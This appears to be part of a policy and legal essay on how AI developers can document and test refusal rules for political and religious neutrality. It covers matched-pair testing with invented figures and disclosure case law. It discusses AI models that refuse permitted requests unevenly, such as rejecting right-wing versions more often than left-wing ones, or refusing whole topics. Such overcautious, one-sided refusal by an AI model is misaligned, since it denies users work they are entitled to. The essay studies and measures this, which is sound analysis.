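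| Requests to refuse | A passage calling Muslims vermin; the same passage about evangelical Christians; the same about atheists | A plan to bomb an abortion clinic; a plan to bomb an anti-abortion pregnancy center |
| Requests to answer | An essay calling Catholic teaching on divorce cruel; an essay calling Islamic dress rules unjust | A history of attacks on either kind of building; a security plan for either |
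| Permitted partial answer | Criticism of the belief without the insults; analysis of a leaflet the user supplies | How police have prevented such attacks, without materials, quantities or advice about targets |
| Evidence for the rule | Hate-crime statistics; studies of dehumanizing language, which mostly show correlation | Court cases in which attackers used written instructions; expert tests of what the model adds to public sources |
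| Approved by | Head of content policy, after review by two people with opposing politics | Head of safety, after review by an explosives specialist |
| Change history | February: adopted. May: added examples about evangelicals and atheists, because the model had refused insults to some faiths only | February: adopted as "aid to extremist violence". June: removed "extremist", because graders had applied the word unevenly |

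The developer can check the test by swapping the group or cause in a request and asking a grader to apply the test again. If the answer changes, the wording or the grader is biased. The examples matter as much as the test because graders and models learn from them. A rule with examples from only one side is likely to produce refusals on that side.

Partial answers matter because a developer could make any rule look neutral by refusing everything near the subject. OpenAI rejects that approach, calling a refusal to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". OpenAI also lets its models translate or summarize sensitive material that the user has pasted in, since the user already has it. A similar provision would let a historian translate a hateful pamphlet, whichever group it attacks.

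In the approval field, the developer should name the role of the person who made the decision. OpenAI reports that anyone at the company may propose changes to the Model Spec and that a broad group from several departments approves them. Such a group is more likely to notice a slanted rule, but an investigator will want to question the person who made the decision.

The company should record what changed and who asked for the change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize revisions to the Model Spec by date, such as the September 2025 switch from flat refusals to "safe completion", but usually explain the reasons only briefly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) remains online with a notice that a newer version has replaced it. Neither practice would show whether an official had demanded a change. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic promoted its political neutrality while the Trump administration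 was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". A company can respond to public criticism without being coerced, but if an official privately threatened it, a dated record of who asked for the change would be its best evidence under *Vullo*.

The attack record is neutral in every relevant sense, because the test works the same way if nobody mentions a cause. The record on degrading passages can show that the developer protects every faith equally, but a court following *R.A.V.* would still call the rule viewpoint-based, because the rule forbids only contempt. Rewording the rule won't solve this, because contempt is the harm it is meant to prevent.

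Because of the same record, the developer also has to explain why its rule protects religions but not political parties. Covering parties would make the model refuse much ordinary political invective, but leaving them out lets a user get the model to call Republicans or Democrats vermin but not Methodists. The developer's best reason is probably that antidiscrimination laws usually make the same distinction, which at least shows that the company did not invent it to help one party.

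It is harder to write a neutral rule for praise of past attackers than for attack instructions. Suppose the developer refuses any poem that celebrates a person who killed for a political cause. That rule names no viewpoint, but it would bar a poem in honor of John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid on Harpers Ferry in 1859. If the developer made an exception because slavery was evil, it would be approving his cause. A more neutral rule would refuse only poems that celebrate attacks from the past 30 years, which are the most likely to inspire imitators and hurt victims' families. The cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but a tester could apply it to any movement.

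### Why the record fails for the election article

The false story about election fraud seems to fit the same form. The harm is that voters may wrongly believe officials changed the result. The test could be whether the article presents as fact an election claim that the evidence contradicts. This wording mentions no party, and the developer could list one false story that blames Democrats and another that blames Republicans.

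The word "contradicts" causes the difficulty. A grader can apply the test to the degrading passage just by reading it. To apply it to the election article, the grader has to know what happened in the election, so somebody must decide each disputed claim separately. The record would then need a new evidence field for every allegation. The neutral wording does not control these decisions, but they would determine which party's stories the model refuses.

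A developer might avoid this by deferring to officials. Its model could refuse to write a news article claiming that fraud changed a certified result unless a court or election authority had agreed. That rule is predictable, but it protects whoever won the official dispute. In the 1948 Democratic primary for the Senate in Texas, Lyndon Johnson won by 87 votes after about 200 late ballots appeared in one precinct, known as Box 13. The party certified his win, and court challenges failed. Many historians believe that his supporters stuffed the box, so under this rule the model would refuse to write an article that is probably true.

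Falsehood alone isn't enough reason to refuse, either. OpenAI wants its model to invent government statistics for a satirical article when asked, because readers don't expect satire to be true. The harm in the election case depends on whether the user will pass the story off as real, which the model usually can't know. OpenAI was still adjusting its approach to false premises in August 2026, when its release notes listed a clarification on the subject.

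The best available rule is probably to give a partial answer to every request involving a fraud claim, which avoids most of the need to judge which claims are false. The model could write an article reporting who made the allegation and what courts or officials found, or it could write the requested story and clearly label it as fiction. Supporters of either party would receive the same treatment. However, a user with a true but unproved story would also get the cautious version. A user who wanted a convincing fake would get less than they asked for, and a neutrality statute that covers "slanted" answers might count that as discrimination.

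### Checking the rule with matched pairs

A written refusal criterion doesn't show how the model behaves. In March 2026, OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests designed to cover as many of its rules as possible with a few examples each. The tests are useful for finding rules that the model ignores, but a few examples per rule can't reveal a modest difference in how it treats political sides.

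A developer could instead send its model 500 matched pairs of requests, each with a left-wing and a right-wing version. The numbers below are invented.

| | Right version refused | Right version answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Left version refused** | 20 | 12 |
| **Left version answered** | 30 | 438 |

The model refused 32 of the 500 left versions (20 + 12), or 6.4 percent, and 50 of the right versions (20 + 30), or 10 percent. The question is whether a model that treats both sides alike could easily produce that gap by chance.

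McNemar's test answers it by ignoring the 458 pairs that the model treated the same way, because they contain no information about which side it favors. That leaves 42 pairs in which it refused only one version. If the model had no tendency either way, each of these would be like a coin toss, and about 21 would fall on each side. The actual split was 12 to 30. The test squares the difference and divides it by the total:

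(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.71

By chance alone, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time, and a result of 7.71 or more about once in 180 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is an estimate, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 points.

The test is less useful for a model that seldom refuses. If a model declined only 1 percent of requests, 500 pairs would produce about ten refusals. Even if each refusal fell in a different pair, at least nine of the ten would have to be on the same side for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The developer would need to use thousands of pairs or concentrate on requests close to the boundary of a rule.

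The first step is to read the 42 uneven pairs. Some may not be true opposites, and in others the grader may have mistaken a cautious answer for a refusal. In their multilingual study, Amayuelas and colleagues dropped two topics, "trust" and "political orientation", because the prompts named an attitude rather than a position that someone could argue for or against.

The developer should then sort the pairs by topic. Suppose 21 of the 42 concern immigration, and the model refused only the left version in 3 of those and only the right version in 18. The remaining 21 pairs split 9 to 12, which gives (12 − 9)² / 21 = 0.43, a difference that chance could easily produce. The problem would then lie in how the model handles immigration, not in a general preference for the left. This would be unsurprising, because immigration was also among the least even-handed topics in the multilingual study.

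Sorting can produce false alarms. A developer that checks 20 topics at the 5 percent threshold should expect about one even if its model is perfectly even-handed. It should therefore confirm the immigration result with new prompts before changing anything. These should be worded differently, since phrasing had a large effect on the answers in that study.

The next step is to find out what stopped each request. Filter logs show which requests a filter blocked, and engineers can check whether the system prompt caused a refusal by removing it and sending the request again. If the refusals come from the trained model, the developer can count how many training examples on immigration ended in a refusal for each side. It can also ask graders to score the examples again with the sides swapped.

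In 438 pairs the model answered both versions, but one answer may have been much weaker than the other. Separately comparing the length, evidence and hedging of the answers in those pairs would catch differences that the refusal test misses.

The 12-to-30 split does not show intent, because it would look the same whether an executive had ordered it or a contractor had carelessly written lopsided examples. The developer's conduct before and after the test is much better evidence. If the company wrote the neutral rule in February, found the gap in May and began retraining in June, the dates suggest an accident. If a manager read the result and wrote "leave it, those users complain anyway", the same split would support a serious case of deliberate discrimination.

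### The record's value and danger in a legal dispute

A record like this would help most under a law that requires proof of intent, such as the first version of Texas's HB 149. Disputes about intent often resemble employment cases, in which an employer gives a reason for firing someone and the worker tries to prove it is a pretext. Employers do better if they wrote the reason down before the dispute, and worse if they did not apply it to other employees. A developer with a dated neutral rule, opposing examples and regular paired tests would probably defeat a charge of intent (about an 80 percent chance), even if its refusals were uneven.

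The record would also help a government vendor. The budget office's memo M-26-04 calls mainly for documents, and the final purchasing clause requires vendors to supply testing methods on request. A vendor that already keeps these records could answer quickly without having to invent a rationale under pressure. Publishing the rule would also weaken any FTC claim that the company had hidden it.

The main danger is that investigators can demand the same file. The enacted Texas law lets the attorney general ask for a description of a system's safeguards and limitations after one complaint, and the FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on theirs. Attorney-client privilege would protect a request for legal advice about the immigration result, but not the test itself or an ordinary policy that a lawyer happened to read. A company that defends itself by citing its lawyers' advice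 usually gives up the privilege for that advice.

Some lawyers may therefore advise a company not to test at all, which is probably bad advice for a large developer. Outsiders can run paired prompts without permission, and if the company has no record of its own, staff emails and chat messages will be the evidence of its reasons. But a company that tests should decide in advance how large a gap requires a fix and who must fix it, because an unexplained failure to act on a bad result is worse than a gap it never found.

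The other danger is that a published rule can become a promise. Since the late 1990s the FTC has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could treat a refusal policy the same way. The published documents differ in how much risk they create:

- In February 2025 OpenAI described the Model Spec as "intended to be comprehensive, fully covering all the reasons" it wants models to refuse. If a subpoena had turned up an unpublished refusal rule, that sentence would have been the FTC's best evidence. The October version is safer, because it concedes that the public text may leave out details.
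- OpenAI also commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. "Never" makes this easy to break, but "intentionally" protects the company from mistakes.
- Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) states that people who ask Claude about politics should get "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses". "Should" expresses a goal, so a single bad answer would not make the sentence false.

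Courts treat stated goals more leniently than factual claims. In a 2017 securities case against Hewlett-Packard, the Ninth Circuit held that the company's ethics code was aspirational and did not promise that its executives would follow it. OpenAI similarly describes the Model Spec as partly a target for its models, not a guarantee of their current behavior. The FTC applies a different law and asks what reasonable consumers would understand, but OpenAI's disclaimer would probably defeat a case based on occasional failures. The disclaimer would help less if OpenAI knew of a large, lasting gap between a rule and its models' behavior and kept advertising the rule.

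Outsiders can measure how closely a model follows its developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Both models are old, but a regulator could repeat the test on current ones.

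A company can withdraw a promise, but people notice. In January 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), OpenAI dropped a line from a policy paper that had called for AI models to be politically unbiased by default. A spokesperson said the change was meant to streamline the document. Services such as ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, also keep copies of old policies, so a company can't rely on an earlier version disappearing.

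The safest thing for a company to publish is a dated fact, such as "In our October test, the model refused 6.4 percent of left-wing requests and 10 percent of matching right-wing ones." That result is embarrassing, but if it is accurate, nobody can accuse the company of breaking a promise by publishing it. The company could also publish dated versions of the test, the examples and the change history, leaving out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI notes that detailed policies on dangerous information can themselves contain it.

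### Can a government demand the record?

A state might want every developer to publish these records. The leading case on forced disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of its services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. This test is much easier for a law to pass than strict or intermediate scrutiny.

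The Court limited the *Zauderer* rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required some clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about state-funded abortions available elsewhere. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice did not concern the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial subject.

The Ninth Circuit applied these principles to content rules in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California's AB 587 made large social media companies post their terms of service and report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court rejected California's argument that the reports contained only facts about existing policies, because a company that has to describe its rules in the state's categories takes a position on what belongs in them. It applied strict scrutiny and held that the reporting rules would probably fail. In 2025 the state settled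 and agreed not to enforce them, but the duty to post terms of service remained.

Another 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a requirement even closer to the refusal record. A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to report whether their products could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about which content is harmful.

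Under these cases, a state could probably require a developer to publish some fields of the record but not others. The wording of the rule, the date it took effect and the permitted partial answer are facts about the company's own product. The harm and the evidence are opinions about speech, and a law requiring their publication would have perhaps a one-in-four chance of surviving. Refusal counts fall in between. How often the model declined a standard set of prompts is a fact, but the state would have to choose the prompts and decide which ones are opposites, and the developer could object to being forced to endorse those choices.

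The closest test involving AI models is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of the data used to train them, including its sources, general types, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague. Supporters of the law can reply that a list of data sources is as factual as a lawyer's fee terms. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case proceeds, and no final decision appears to have followed.

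If AB 2013 survives, states will have a precedent for requiring factual disclosures about how developers build their models. That precedent would not extend to a developer's reasons for refusing requests, and the disclosures AB 2013 requires reveal little about refusals. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so the example conversations that teach a model what to decline appear to count as training data. But the law requires only a high-level summary of that data. A developer could probably comply by listing "conversations written by contractors for safety training", without revealing whether those conversations include more refusals of one side's requests than the other's.
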